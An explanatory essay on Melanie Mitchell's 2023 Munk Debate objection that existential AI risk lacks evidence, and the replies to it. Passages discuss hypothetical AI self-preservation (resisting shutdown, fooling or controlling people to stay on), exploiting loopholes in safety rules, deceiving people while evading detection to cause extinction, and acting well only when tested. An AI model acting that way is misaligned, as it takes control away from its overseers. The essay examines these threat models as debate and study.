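# Melanie Mitchell's objection at the 2023 Munk Debate that claims of existential risk from AI lack evidence

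## What did Mitchell argue at the 2023 Munk Debate?

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Four scientists debated the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", with Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark in favour and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against. Mitchell's main objection was that nobody had produced scientific evidence of such a threat. She argued that fears of human extinction from AI come from speculation and science fiction, and that spreading them is itself harmful.

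Bengio worked at the Université de Montréal, and LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton. The three had developed deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Tegmark was a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, and wrote the popular book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

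The debate took place in Toronto in June 2023, amid public warnings about AI. In March, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system trained to predict text). Its fluency surprised many researchers, including Bengio. That same month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of more powerful systems. On 30 May, three weeks before the debate, hundreds of experts, including Bengio, Hinton and the heads of several leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

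Rudyard Griffiths, who chairs the series, moderated. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short turn for rebuttal. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt (2023), a viewer who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, reports that about 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. Griffiths also interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet, published the interviews.

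### The terms and the case for the resolution

Griffiths used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but excludes a disaster that kills millions of people and leaves the rest able to rebuild. Mitchell relied on this distinction throughout the debate.

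Both sides also argued about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would be, in Bostrom's words, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Alignment, which also came up often, means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend.

Tegmark saw three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals, much as people have driven other species extinct as a side effect of making money. Someone might order an obedient superintelligence to kill as many people as possible. Or humans might be outcompeted, because companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions would beat those that don't, until people controlled nothing and the economy no longer needed them.

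Bengio put more weight on uncertainty. He told Griffiths that he did not know when superhuman AI would arrive and would worry even if it were 20 years away, because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, but he worried about later systems, for which staying switched on would be a useful subgoal, a step toward another goal. A machine that needs to survive to finish its task may also need to control its surroundings, including the people in them.

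### The objection as an argument

Mitchell did not present her case in numbered steps, but her opening statement, her rebuttal and her interview fit together like this:

1. The claim that AI could end humanity is extreme, and people should accept such a claim only on scientific evidence.
2. Today's AI systems have no goals or desires of their own. They are tools.
3. Nothing in science shows that superintelligence is near, and people have wrongly predicted it since the 1950s.
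4. A machine could destroy humanity, through malice or by misreading its instructions, only if it were a superintelligence.
5. People who tried to destroy humanity with AI would still have to get past the many protections of a complex society, and nothing shows that AI would let them.
6. So no scientific evidence at present supports the claim that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The claim is speculation.
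7. Spreading this speculation misleads people about AI, distracts them from the harms it already does, and could cost them its benefits.

*Conclusion:* people should reject the resolution and concentrate on the harms for which there is evidence.

The step from premise 6 to the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. A lack of evidence is enough to defeat the resolution if the burden falls on those who claim a threat, but it settles much less if the burden falls on those who want to build the technology.

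Other sceptics make similar arguments, sometimes in a stronger form. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfalsifiable, meaning that no test could count against them, and therefore closer to religion than to science. Mitchell's objection does not depend on that premise. She looked for evidence and found none, which allows that evidence could emerge later.

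Mitchell's objection combines a methodological, an empirical and a practical claim, and a listener could accept one without the others. The methodological claim (premise 1) is that people should judge threats on data and scientific evidence. It applies to any technology, and Bengio or Tegmark could have agreed with it while disputing what counts as evidence. In the interview, Mitchell tied it to the size of the claim, saying that killing off all of humanity is "such an extreme" that people have to be very careful about proposing it.

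Mitchell argued the empirical claim, premises 2 to 5, in the most detail. "Right now, we know that these systems have no agency of their own," she told Griffiths. People find it hard not to see a mind in a chatbot because they habitually project intelligence and goals onto whatever speaks to them. Mitchell thought the news coverage had the same fault. Her example was a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

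She also doubted that training on text could give a machine a person's grasp of the world. People have bodies, and from infancy they push and pull things to learn how the world works. Much of what they learn this way isn't written on Wikipedia or the other sites that language models learn from. She accepted that the brain is a machine and that people could in principle build another as intelligent. But she argued that human intelligence is a specialised biological machine that fits human problems, needs and social life. She added that those who talk of superintelligence seldom make clear what they mean by it or why it should be easy to build.

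Mitchell also pointed out that people were already predicting in the 1950s and 1960s that superintelligent machines would threaten humanity. She argued that they were wrong then and that people who say the same today are wrong too. She had drawn on this history before, in an exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The CCC Blog, a computing-research site, reports her saying that seven decades of work had shown AI to be much harder than researchers expected. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of a breakthrough, but it bears only on timing and cannot show that a superintelligent machine would be safe once built.

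Mitchell's practical claim, premise 7, is that alarm about extinction could itself do harm. She compared talk of extinction with unfounded fears about vaccines. If such fears led a government to restrict or halt vaccination, people would lose a real benefit because of an imaginary risk. She saw a similar danger for AI in science, health care and education, and told Griffiths that putting forward the extinction scenario "could even wipe out some of its potential benefits for humanity". She also worried that imaginary harms were taking effort that should go to the disinformation and bias AI was already spreading, and to the job losses it might cause.

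Despite her doubts about existential risk, Mitchell said in the interview that she was "very optimistic" about governments' attempts to regulate AI, though she noted that some companies ask for rules in public and lobby against them elsewhere. She also suggested why people make claims of existential risk. Researchers, she said, like to think that their work will change the world, and some come to "believe their own speculations about what might happen too strongly". She added that it is "great marketing" for a company to call its product powerful enough to destroy humanity.

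Whether alarm about AI is a harmful distraction or a sensible warning depends on whether Mitchell's empirical claim is right. The vaccine comparison works because large bodies of data show that vaccines are safe, so fear of them is mistaken as well as unsupported. Mitchell did not have, and could not have had, comparable data about superintelligence.

### Her answers to three scenarios

In her opening statement, Mitchell discussed three scenarios in which AI might destroy humanity: a superintelligence turns malevolent, a well-meaning machine misinterprets its instructions, or people use AI as a weapon.

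Mitchell spent the least time on the scenario of a malevolent machine. She argued that a system without desires cannot wish anyone harm, and she saw no prospect of a superintelligence that could in the foreseeable future. This argument depends entirely on premises 2 and 3, so it is only as strong as they are.

Alignment researchers more often discuss the scenario in which a machine misreads its instructions, since it requires no malice. In Russell's version, which Mitchell had criticised years before the debate, a superintelligent climate-control system has orders to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and concludes that the best method is to reduce the human population to zero.

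Mitchell thought the story contradicted itself. To carry out such a plan against human resistance, the machine would have to understand what people believe, how they would react, and how to outwit them. A machine that understood people that well would also know that they asked it to fix the climate so that they could go on living. The story therefore needs a machine that is smarter than humans in every respect yet lacks the common sense of an ordinary adult. If a machine did lack common sense, she added, nobody would have good reason to give it unlimited resources and let it act unchecked.

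Mitchell argued that a machine with common sense would not misread the request. This assumes that a machine that understands what people want would also act on it, which is the step her opponents would attack. She also argued that a machine lacking common sense would not be a superintelligence and that people should control it closely, an answer that relies on people behaving prudently.

Mitchell had defended that step at more length in an earlier essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). She argued that general intelligence is a tightly integrated whole, in which reasoning can't easily be separated from emotions, social judgment and a sense of self. In her view, an intelligent machine's goals would develop with the rest of its mind as it lived in human society, rather than being "inserted" by engineers, and common sense and values would temper them. She suspected that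 a mind needs its apparent flaws, such as emotion and "irrational" bias, to be generally intelligent.

Mitchell used an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered that perhaps it would not. Human neurons do rapid calculations, but no one can use them to total a grocery bill. A thinking machine might similarly be unable to use its own circuits for arithmetic. If so, it would be wrong to picture a humanlike mind with a computer's speed and precision.

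Mitchell wrote "I can't prove it" of her view that intelligence comes only with these limits. In the same essay, she also wrote that speculation about superintelligence cannot guide policy until people understand intelligence better. Her own theory of what a superintelligence would be like is open to the same objection, because it is an expert's considered judgment about a machine that nobody has built.

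Mitchell had already made this argument in a 2021 Munk podcast debate with Russell. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts her claim that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions, and that a machine that didn't shouldn't be called intelligent. The argument is partly about the word "intelligent", because a machine could fail her definition and still be very good at achieving its goals.

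Mitchell conceded more on the use of AI as a weapon. When Griffiths asked which of her opponents' arguments she found most credible, she replied that "the bad actor scenario is the only plausible one", though she still did not think it existential. She argued on stage that terrorists could attack with or without AI and that instructions for making weapons were already online. The question for her was whether AI gives people a new and uniquely powerful means of destroying humanity, and she did not believe that it does. She also did not accept that the misuse of a technology makes research on it an existential threat.

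This answer relies on the idea of resilience, which Mitchell takes from her own field, the study of complex systems. Griffiths suggested that complex systems are fragile and that AI might be one strain too many for an overloaded world. Mitchell replied that they are also resilient. She argued that institutions and technologies give society "layers of complexity that protect us in some way against any sudden shock", and that an attacker would need a long series of unlikely events to get through all of them.

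That is a fair reason to think extinction would be harder to cause than films suggest, but it is weak evidence. Mitchell didn't estimate how large a shock society can absorb, and no superintelligence caused any of the shocks it has survived so far. Her reply also concerns sudden shocks, while the loss of control that Tegmark described would be gradual. When Griffiths raised that possibility separately, she said that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough "in any near future" to replace people in every part of life, and added, "I just don't see any evidence for that."

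Mitchell used phrases like "near future" throughout her case, and she was open about the limit they set. Asked what AI will be like 500 years from now, she said, "There's no way I could possibly answer." Von Wendt recalls that she also would not put a probability on extinction during the discussion, though he took her to mean something tiny. The resolution had no time limit, so strictly speaking Mitchell argued against a narrower proposition, that AI threatens humanity within a period about which scientists can say something useful.

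### LeCun's different ground

LeCun sided with Mitchell and shared her scorn for science fiction, but for a different reason. He expected human-level AI to arrive and engineers to make it safe. He told Griffiths that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like turbojet safety. Nobody has yet invented a design for human-level AI, so demanding proof today that it will be safe is "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". Decades of hard work have since made jets safe enough that passengers board them without worry.

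He expected developers to start with systems well below human intelligence, run them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) where they could be switched off, and make them smarter only as developers learned to control them. He also argued that a smart machine would not want power. Humans and chimpanzees seek dominance because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies, but he said orangutans have no such desire, and designers can leave it out of machines. If safety proved impossible, he expected people to stop, as they did in the 1950s with plans for nuclear-powered cars. And if criminals got hold of powerful AI, he thought their more numerous and better-funded opponents would have stronger AI.

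Unlike Mitchell, LeCun conceded that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe." He said they would remain unsafe if scaling them up ever produced human-level intelligence, which he doubted would happen. He proposed a different design that would act only to meet set objectives within built-in safety constraints. He had not built it and admitted, "We don't know if it works," but said he was not worried.

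Rapid progress towards superintelligence would therefore have weakened Mitchell's case against the resolution but not LeCun's. A failure by engineers to control their systems would have hurt LeCun's case far more than hers. LeCun's confidence is also hard to reconcile with Mitchell's demand for data, since he was vouching for the safety of a machine that existed only as a plan.

The economist Joshua Gans, who sat in the audience and opposed the resolution both before and after the debate, wrote the next day in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that LeCun's advice to trust the scientists made him "very nervous". He found all four speakers too superficial to be convincing. He thought Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised, but that one was pessimistic and the other optimistic, and there was no solid evidence that could bring them together.

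### The vote

The Munk Debates poll the audience before and after, and the side that gains votes wins. Before the debate, 67% supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. By von Wendt's count of the people visible in the recording, it looked close to a tie. The organisers then emailed ballots, and the final tally was 64% in favour and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

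It is a very small win. The organisers did not say how many people answered the email, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Even a random sample of 500 audience members would have a margin of error of about four points either way, which is larger than the swing. A few days later Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net shift does not show how many people changed their minds, since some may have switched in each direction. Nearly two-thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat after hearing Mitchell argue that there was no evidence for it.

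## How did Bengio, Tegmark and later critics reply?

Bengio and Tegmark disputed almost every premise of Mitchell's case but gave little of the direct evidence she asked for. They mostly argued that she set the wrong standard of evidence or put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Other researchers and listeners joined the argument online within days, and Bengio wrote two long replies to sceptics, in June 2023 and July 2024.

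### Proving that AI is safe

In his rebuttal, Tegmark responded to Mitchell's demand for evidence by asking his opponents for extraordinary evidence that AI is not a threat, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording. His side argued that makers of powerful AI should carry the same burden as drug companies, which can't sell a new medicine until they have persuaded a regulator that it is safe. In his interview with The Hub, Tegmark said that drug companies had once asked for trust too, until scandals over deadly medicines ended self-regulation.

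The usual answer to a demand for proof of safety is that nobody can prove a negative. LeCun said on stage that the science-fiction scenarios are impossible to disprove but that the risk is negligible. Drug regulators, though, require trials that meet a set standard, which companies regularly pass, rather than proof that a medicine can never hurt anyone. The difficulty for Tegmark is that nobody has designed a comparable trial for superintelligence. Developers can test only what they have built, and a test of a sufficiently dangerous system might itself go wrong.

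The medical rule also covers only what companies may sell, and it keeps an untested pill off the market even if the pill is harmless. Tegmark therefore had a good argument for not building superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe, but he did not show that AI threatens humanity, as the resolution claimed.

He partly closed that gap by defending a weaker claim. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a retrospective, quotes him as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." A risk can be above zero and still negligible, so on this reading he and LeCun hardly disagreed. Taken literally, the standard would also make almost any powerful technology an existential threat.

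Bengio later gave a version of the burden-of-proof argument that is easier to defend. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argued that the stakes are very high, the basic case for danger is plausible, and nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human machine behave as intended. He said people should therefore want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about".

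Some sceptics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio replied that the probabilities here are not tiny. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. That answers the comparison with Pascal but not Mitchell's objection, because she thought experts' opinions on this subject were also speculation. Bengio granted that such polls alone are not enough to drive policy.

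### The teapot and the trend

Bengio also answered a comparison with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot. Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to find, orbits the sun. People couldn't refute the claim, but they would have no reason to believe it. Bengio said there was no evidence of a teapot in space but clear evidence that AI systems had been getting more capable.

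He was right that the two cases differ. His 2024 essay charts AI scores since 2000 on tests of image recognition, speech, language and mathematics, and on many of them AI had passed the human level. The trend supports one part of the case, that very capable machines are more likely, but it provides little evidence about whether they would turn on people or could overcome human defences.

Mitchell also doubted that the trend led to superintelligence. Bengio took up a version of this doubt in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), published two days after the debate. He wrote that researchers often reach the top of one mountain only to find another behind it, and that AI might well face an obstacle nobody had yet seen, but also might not. He had shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

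Bengio thought that work should start now even if the longer forecasts were right, because laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, as with climate change. Sceptics answer that nobody could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio said he used to think the same way, but replied that some rules, such as licensing, audits and duties to report, don't depend on a technology's exact form, and that governments already regulate dangerous biological agents without knowing which germ someone might use.

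He admitted that regulators face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control early on, when people know least about its effects. The argument for preparing early is sound if the risk is real, but it isn't evidence for the risk.

LeCun had a design for safe AI, and Bengio argued that anyone who proposes a solution has admitted there is a problem. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who published a critique of the debate five days later, made the same point with an analogy to city fires. Fires seldom spread through modern cities because fire departments and building codes stop them. An outsider can reasonably call the danger small, but the fire chief can't, because his department's work is part of what keeps it small. This argument doesn't answer Mitchell, who did not think there was a problem to solve.

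### Forecasts that failed in both directions

Mitchell had pointed to 70 years of wrong predictions that thinking machines were near. Tegmark replied that researchers had also underestimated progress. He told Griffiths that as recently as three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought it would take decades for a machine to master language and pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Bengio said he had been one of them.

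LeCun remembered it differently, saying in his interview that the progress was "not particularly surprising for us from the conceptual point of view" and that the public was surprised because it saw only the finished products. Tegmark's claim that the researchers were "all wrong" was therefore too strong, but Bengio's admission about his own forecast is hard to dismiss. AI researchers have made errors in both directions, so they should not be confident in either. This counts equally against Mitchell's assurance that superintelligence is far off and Tegmark's remark that it might arrive within a year or two.

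Bengio's FAQ breaks the dispute into four statements and asks readers to give each one a probability, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- **A:** within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
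- **D:** if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of B and C is true. Someone who assigns each statement a probability of 50% gets about 19%.

Mitchell would get a tiny number because she would put A close to zero. LeCun could accept a much higher A and still get a tiny number, since he expected engineers to prevent C and better-funded defenders to secure D. The formula treats B and C as independent, although carelessness would make both more likely. Its inputs are also guesses, so it shows where people disagree but doesn't provide the data Mitchell wanted.

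Von Wendt at first mistook one of these probabilities for the final result, reporting that Bengio put existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

### Understanding people without caring about them

Mitchell had argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand what people meant by their instructions. The standard reply is that it might understand and not care. A listener who commented on von Wendt's post thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed a chance to say so plainly on stage. Their side did argue, however, that intelligence can serve good or bad ends and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse.

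Stuart Russell had answered Mitchell two years earlier, in a Munk podcast debate on whether the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our ..." (Munk Debates, *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*). He relied on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. He added that it is very hard to write down everything people value as a single objective for a machine.

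*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* argues that the two were using "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant the ability to steer the future towards many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being responsive and helpful. A corporation that pursues one rigid aim very effectively has a lot of Russell's kind of intelligence and little of Mitchell's, while a friendly dog has the reverse. Russell and Mitchell should have debated whether a machine with only Russell's kind of intelligence would be dangerous.

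Byrnes similarly divided common sense into knowledge of what is the case, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowledge of what people ought to do, such as not murdering a friend to take his belongings. He argued that capable sociopaths have the second kind of knowledge as much as anyone but aren't motivated by it. He expected AI to turn out the same way unless researchers made a specific effort and found new technical ideas.

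In a 2024 essay, Bengio explained how a machine could go wrong even with safety rules. Suppose its makers give it a main goal, G, and a set of safety rules, S, in ordinary language. If G is easy to reach within any reasonable reading of S, nothing bad happens. If G and S conflict, the machine has to search for a way to satisfy both, and the search will favour readings of S that satisfy its wording but not its intent. Companies' lawyers do this with tax and safety laws, and legislators patch the loopholes afterwards. Bengio doubted that people would get many chances to patch the loopholes that a superintelligence found.

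Mitchell could answer from her 2019 essay, where she argued that values and general intelligence develop together. The sociopath is a difficult case for that view, because it shows that even a human being can develop general intelligence without the usual values. But one example shows only that this is possible, not how often machines would turn out that way. Another commenter on von Wendt's post thought the orthogonality thesis almost certainly true but very weak evidence of danger, since developers may find it fairly easy to give a machine good goals. The sociopath example refutes Mitchell's claim that the story contradicts itself, but whether the story is likely depends on how well alignment works in practice.

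### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Bengio argued that a machine without malice could become dangerous because staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal. He thought it might please, fool or control people to stay on. A small mismatch between its goal and what people intended could then matter a great deal, because the machine would have a reason to stop them from correcting it.

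LeCun's point that orangutans don't seek dominance doesn't answer this argument, which doesn't need any drive to dominate. On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe and David Foster criticised Bengio for "unsubstantiated speculation" that machines would necessarily develop a desire to survive. Bengio's argument doesn't need such a desire either, because it treats survival as a useful step towards some other goal. But they were right that he offered no example of an existing system that had behaved this way.

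Mitchell argued that today's systems have no goals. In his FAQ, Bengio replied that some already did. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, gives it something to pursue. A programmer can also add goals to a chatbot from outside, as Auto-GPT did in 2023 by using ChatGPT to work out how to reach a user's goals. Bengio thought that a superhuman AI that only answered questions and had no goals of its own could be safe and useful, but someone could still give it goals by wrapping it in a program like Auto-GPT.

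That weakens Mitchell's second premise considerably, since a tool offers limited reassurance if anyone can turn it into an agent. The rest of Bengio's argument holds only if the machine pursues its goal persistently, understands that people could switch it off, has no stronger reason to let them, and is able to stop them. Survival also matters much less for a ten-minute task than for an open-ended goal. Researchers can test these conditions on existing systems, except for the ability to overpower humanity, and such tests would provide the kind of evidence Mitchell asked for.

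### Thirty years, and the charge of distraction

Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that large language models were a dead end, but thought her too confident. He argued that nobody should be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years away from a given ability. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure corner of the field and people boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. Other researchers were already working on abilities AI might still need, such as a better grasp of cause and effect or of everyday physics. He also thought nobody should be 99% sure that it would take less than 30 years.

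He also thought that 30 years falls well within the "foreseeable future". People save for retirement over longer periods, and climate scientists discuss 2100. If astronomers found a meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

Mitchell never gave a number of years or a level of confidence, so Byrnes was partly arguing against figures he had supplied himself. His examples are also easier to forecast than AI, because astronomers can calculate an orbit and climate scientists have physical models. But if Mitchell meant several decades, she needed much better evidence than the failures of past forecasters.

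Byrnes was harsher about Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. By that logic, he wrote, climate change distracts from obesity and obesity distracts from everything else. More importantly, the argument assumes the resolution is false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as Byrnes believed, the risk deserves attention even at the expense of other serious problems, but if the chance is vanishingly small, it deserves none. People therefore have to estimate the risk before they can call it a distraction.

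A commenter objected that priorities matter because attention and money are limited, and Byrnes accepted that such trade-offs exist. Mitchell's complaint could therefore be right about where to spend effort, but it gives no independent reason to think the risk is small.

Bengio questioned whether the trade-off was as sharp as she suggested. In his FAQ, he asks whether people should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He thought publicity about extinction had sped up political talks on regulating AI in general, and that audits and oversight would help with both bias and catastrophe. He cited statements by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak as evidence, but this evidence is weak because politicians can make such statements without passing laws that reduce bias.

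### The alien fleet

In his best-known example, Byrnes challenges the demand for scientific evidence itself. He imagines astronomers seeing a fleet of alien spaceships through their telescopes, a little closer to Earth each year. Nobody has a mathematical model, tested against data, that gives the probability of the aliens wiping out humanity, but Byrnes argues that it would still be absurd to call that probability negligible.

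He considered one way to build such a model, using the record of species on Earth that have driven others extinct. He thought the model would be unreliable for aliens, but argued that anyone who accepted it for aliens should also accept it for advanced AI, which would have a lot in common with a new intelligent species.

Byrnes's example rebuts a demand for tested quantitative models, but Mitchell asked more broadly for scientific evidence and empirical data, which a sighting of the fleet would provide. In his story the ships are already there and people are unsure only what they will do, whereas Mitchell doubted that there were any ships.

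A closer comparison would be a faint signal that grows stronger every year, with astronomers divided over whether ships are producing it. People would have good reason to investigate the signal and make some preparations, but much less reason to announce an invasion. The story also leaves out an option people have with AI, which is to stop building it.

In his FAQ, Bengio drew a related distinction between "unlikely" and "uncertain". He argued that when a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the right response is to work on clarifying them. This is reasonable, although Mitchell would not have agreed that the scenarios were broadly plausible.

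### What listeners made of the replies

Von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased, thought that Bengio and Tegmark had by far the better arguments but had failed to win people over. He accused Mitchell of "arrogant dismissiveness" and said that she and LeCun relied mostly on the rule of thumb that people have always feared new technology and things have turned out well. He also thought that neither seemed familiar with the orthogonality thesis or the idea of dangerous subgoals. This last criticism is unfair to Mitchell, who had debated the thesis with Russell in 2021 and whose common-sense argument was an attempt to refute it.

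Scarfe and Foster strongly agreed with Mitchell. They complained that Tegmark spoke of AI's enormous "blast radius" without giving a credible mechanism for extinction, and that the debaters discussed what was possible when they should have discussed how likely it was. They concluded that nobody on stage had made a credible case that today's AI is an existential threat. But Bengio had never claimed that it was, and had told Griffiths that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself.

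One commenter on von Wendt's post had almost the opposite view of the debate. They thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, including that AI will probably help with other existential risks. They also thought Tegmark's reversal of the burden of proof was so poor that the organisers should not have invited him. But the commenter still ended up closer to Bengio's position than before, because Mitchell and LeCun had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with.

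## What can count as evidence about AI that has not been built?

Human extinction could never serve as evidence that AI can cause it, because nobody would be left to study it. Until it happens, everyone who asks whether AI can cause it will see that humanity has always survived so far. Survivors of a permanent collapse could work out what had gone wrong, but too late to prevent it. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that no established field has a record of predicting such an event.

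Scientists study disasters that have never happened. Nobody has seen an all-out nuclear war, but physicists have measured blasts, fallout and smoke separately and can estimate what many of them would do together. For superintelligence, researchers can measure how fast AI is improving and how existing systems behave, but not yet how a far more capable system would behave or how well society would withstand it. Mitchell's demand for evidence is reasonable if it concerns these parts of the question, but nobody could meet a demand for evidence about the whole event.

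### When silence counts

Mitchell looked for signs of an existential threat and saw none. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on how likely people would be to see signs if the threat were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. If R stands for "the risk is real" and E for what people have observed, then:

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / [P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | not R) × P(not R)]

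In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a 10% estimate that the risk is real and then sees no warning signs. If there is no risk, there are certain to be no warning signs. If the risk is real, there is still a 90% chance of seeing none at this stage. The new estimate is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90), or 9.1%, so the lack of warning signs has barely changed it. If the chance of seeing none despite a real risk were only 20%, the estimate would fall to 2.2%.

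| What people observe | Chance of this if the risk is real | Chance of this if it is not | New estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign, when a real risk would seldom show yet | 90% | 100% | 9.1% |
| No sign, when a real risk would usually show | 20% | 100% | 2.2% |
| A sign that is common either way | 80% | 60% | 12.9% |
| A sign that is rare unless the risk is real | 80% | 5% | 64% |

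The same test applies to warnings, as the last two rows show. An alarming result is weak evidence of danger if harmless systems would produce it nearly as often as dangerous ones. Laboratory tests that researchers design to provoke misbehaviour may produce results of this kind.

The lack of visible danger from AI systems in June 2023 was only weak evidence against existential risk. Bengio and Tegmark feared later systems, so they would have expected GPT-4 to look harmless. A lack of visible danger from more capable systems is stronger evidence, unless a system behaves well only because it can tell that it is being tested.

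The starting estimate matters too. Someone who starts at 0.1% and sees the rare sign in the last row ends up at only 1.6%. Two people with different starting estimates can therefore accept the same finding, reason correctly and still disagree about whether AI is an emergency.

### Trends, theories and precedents

A trend supports a forecast of the quantity measured, which in Bengio's charts was test scores. Inferring danger from those scores also requires a theory of how capable machines behave.

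Sceptics distrust such theories because they have so many steps. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, complained in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) that believers in the risk start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". A theory with many weak steps is indeed unlikely to be true. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. But if each step has a 90% chance, the whole chain has a 59% chance. Splitting an argument into more steps can also make it look weaker than it is, because people tend to forget that the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones are true, or that disaster could happen in another way.

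A theory becomes evidence when it predicts something people can check. The argument about subgoals, for example, predicts that an AI agent with a task to finish will sometimes resist being switched off. If agents never resisted, even when they had the means and an obvious reason, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Historical comparison has a different weakness, because its result depends largely on the choice of precedent. People have feared many inventions and humanity has survived them all, which is encouraging if superintelligence is like a new technology. But the record is grim if superintelligence is more like a more capable species, as in Steven Byrnes's story of the alien fleet. The encouraging record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would be here to consult it if an invention had wiped out humanity.

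### Scenarios

Scenario analysis describes how a disaster could happen without estimating how likely it is. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) illustrates the method's value with a story about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form computers would take. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles.

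RAND, an American research institute, published the most direct attempt to apply this method to the Munk resolution. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined three ways an AI might try to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberate overheating of the climate. They thought even the world's whole nuclear arsenal would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely spread. They could not rule out extinction by disease, though an AI would probably also have to deal with isolated survivors. They thought mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

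In their analysis, to cause human extinction an AI would have to have that goal, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it while avoiding detection, and keep running without human maintenance.

The RAND study supports Mitchell's view that society is hard to destroy, and it identifies specific obstacles where she appealed to resilience in general. It also undercuts any claim that extinction is physically impossible. It gives no probability, and its list leaves out the slow loss of control that Tegmark described. The study is most useful as evidence because people can watch for its four conditions separately, long before all of them are in place.

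### Asking the experts

A much simpler piece of evidence circulating in 2023 was the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Tegmark repeated it in *Time*. Mitchell published a fact-check of the claim, and the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin set out the figures in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. The claim came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which invited 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Of these, 738 replied, or about 17%. Only 162 of them answered the question behind the claim, and 81 of those gave 10% or more.

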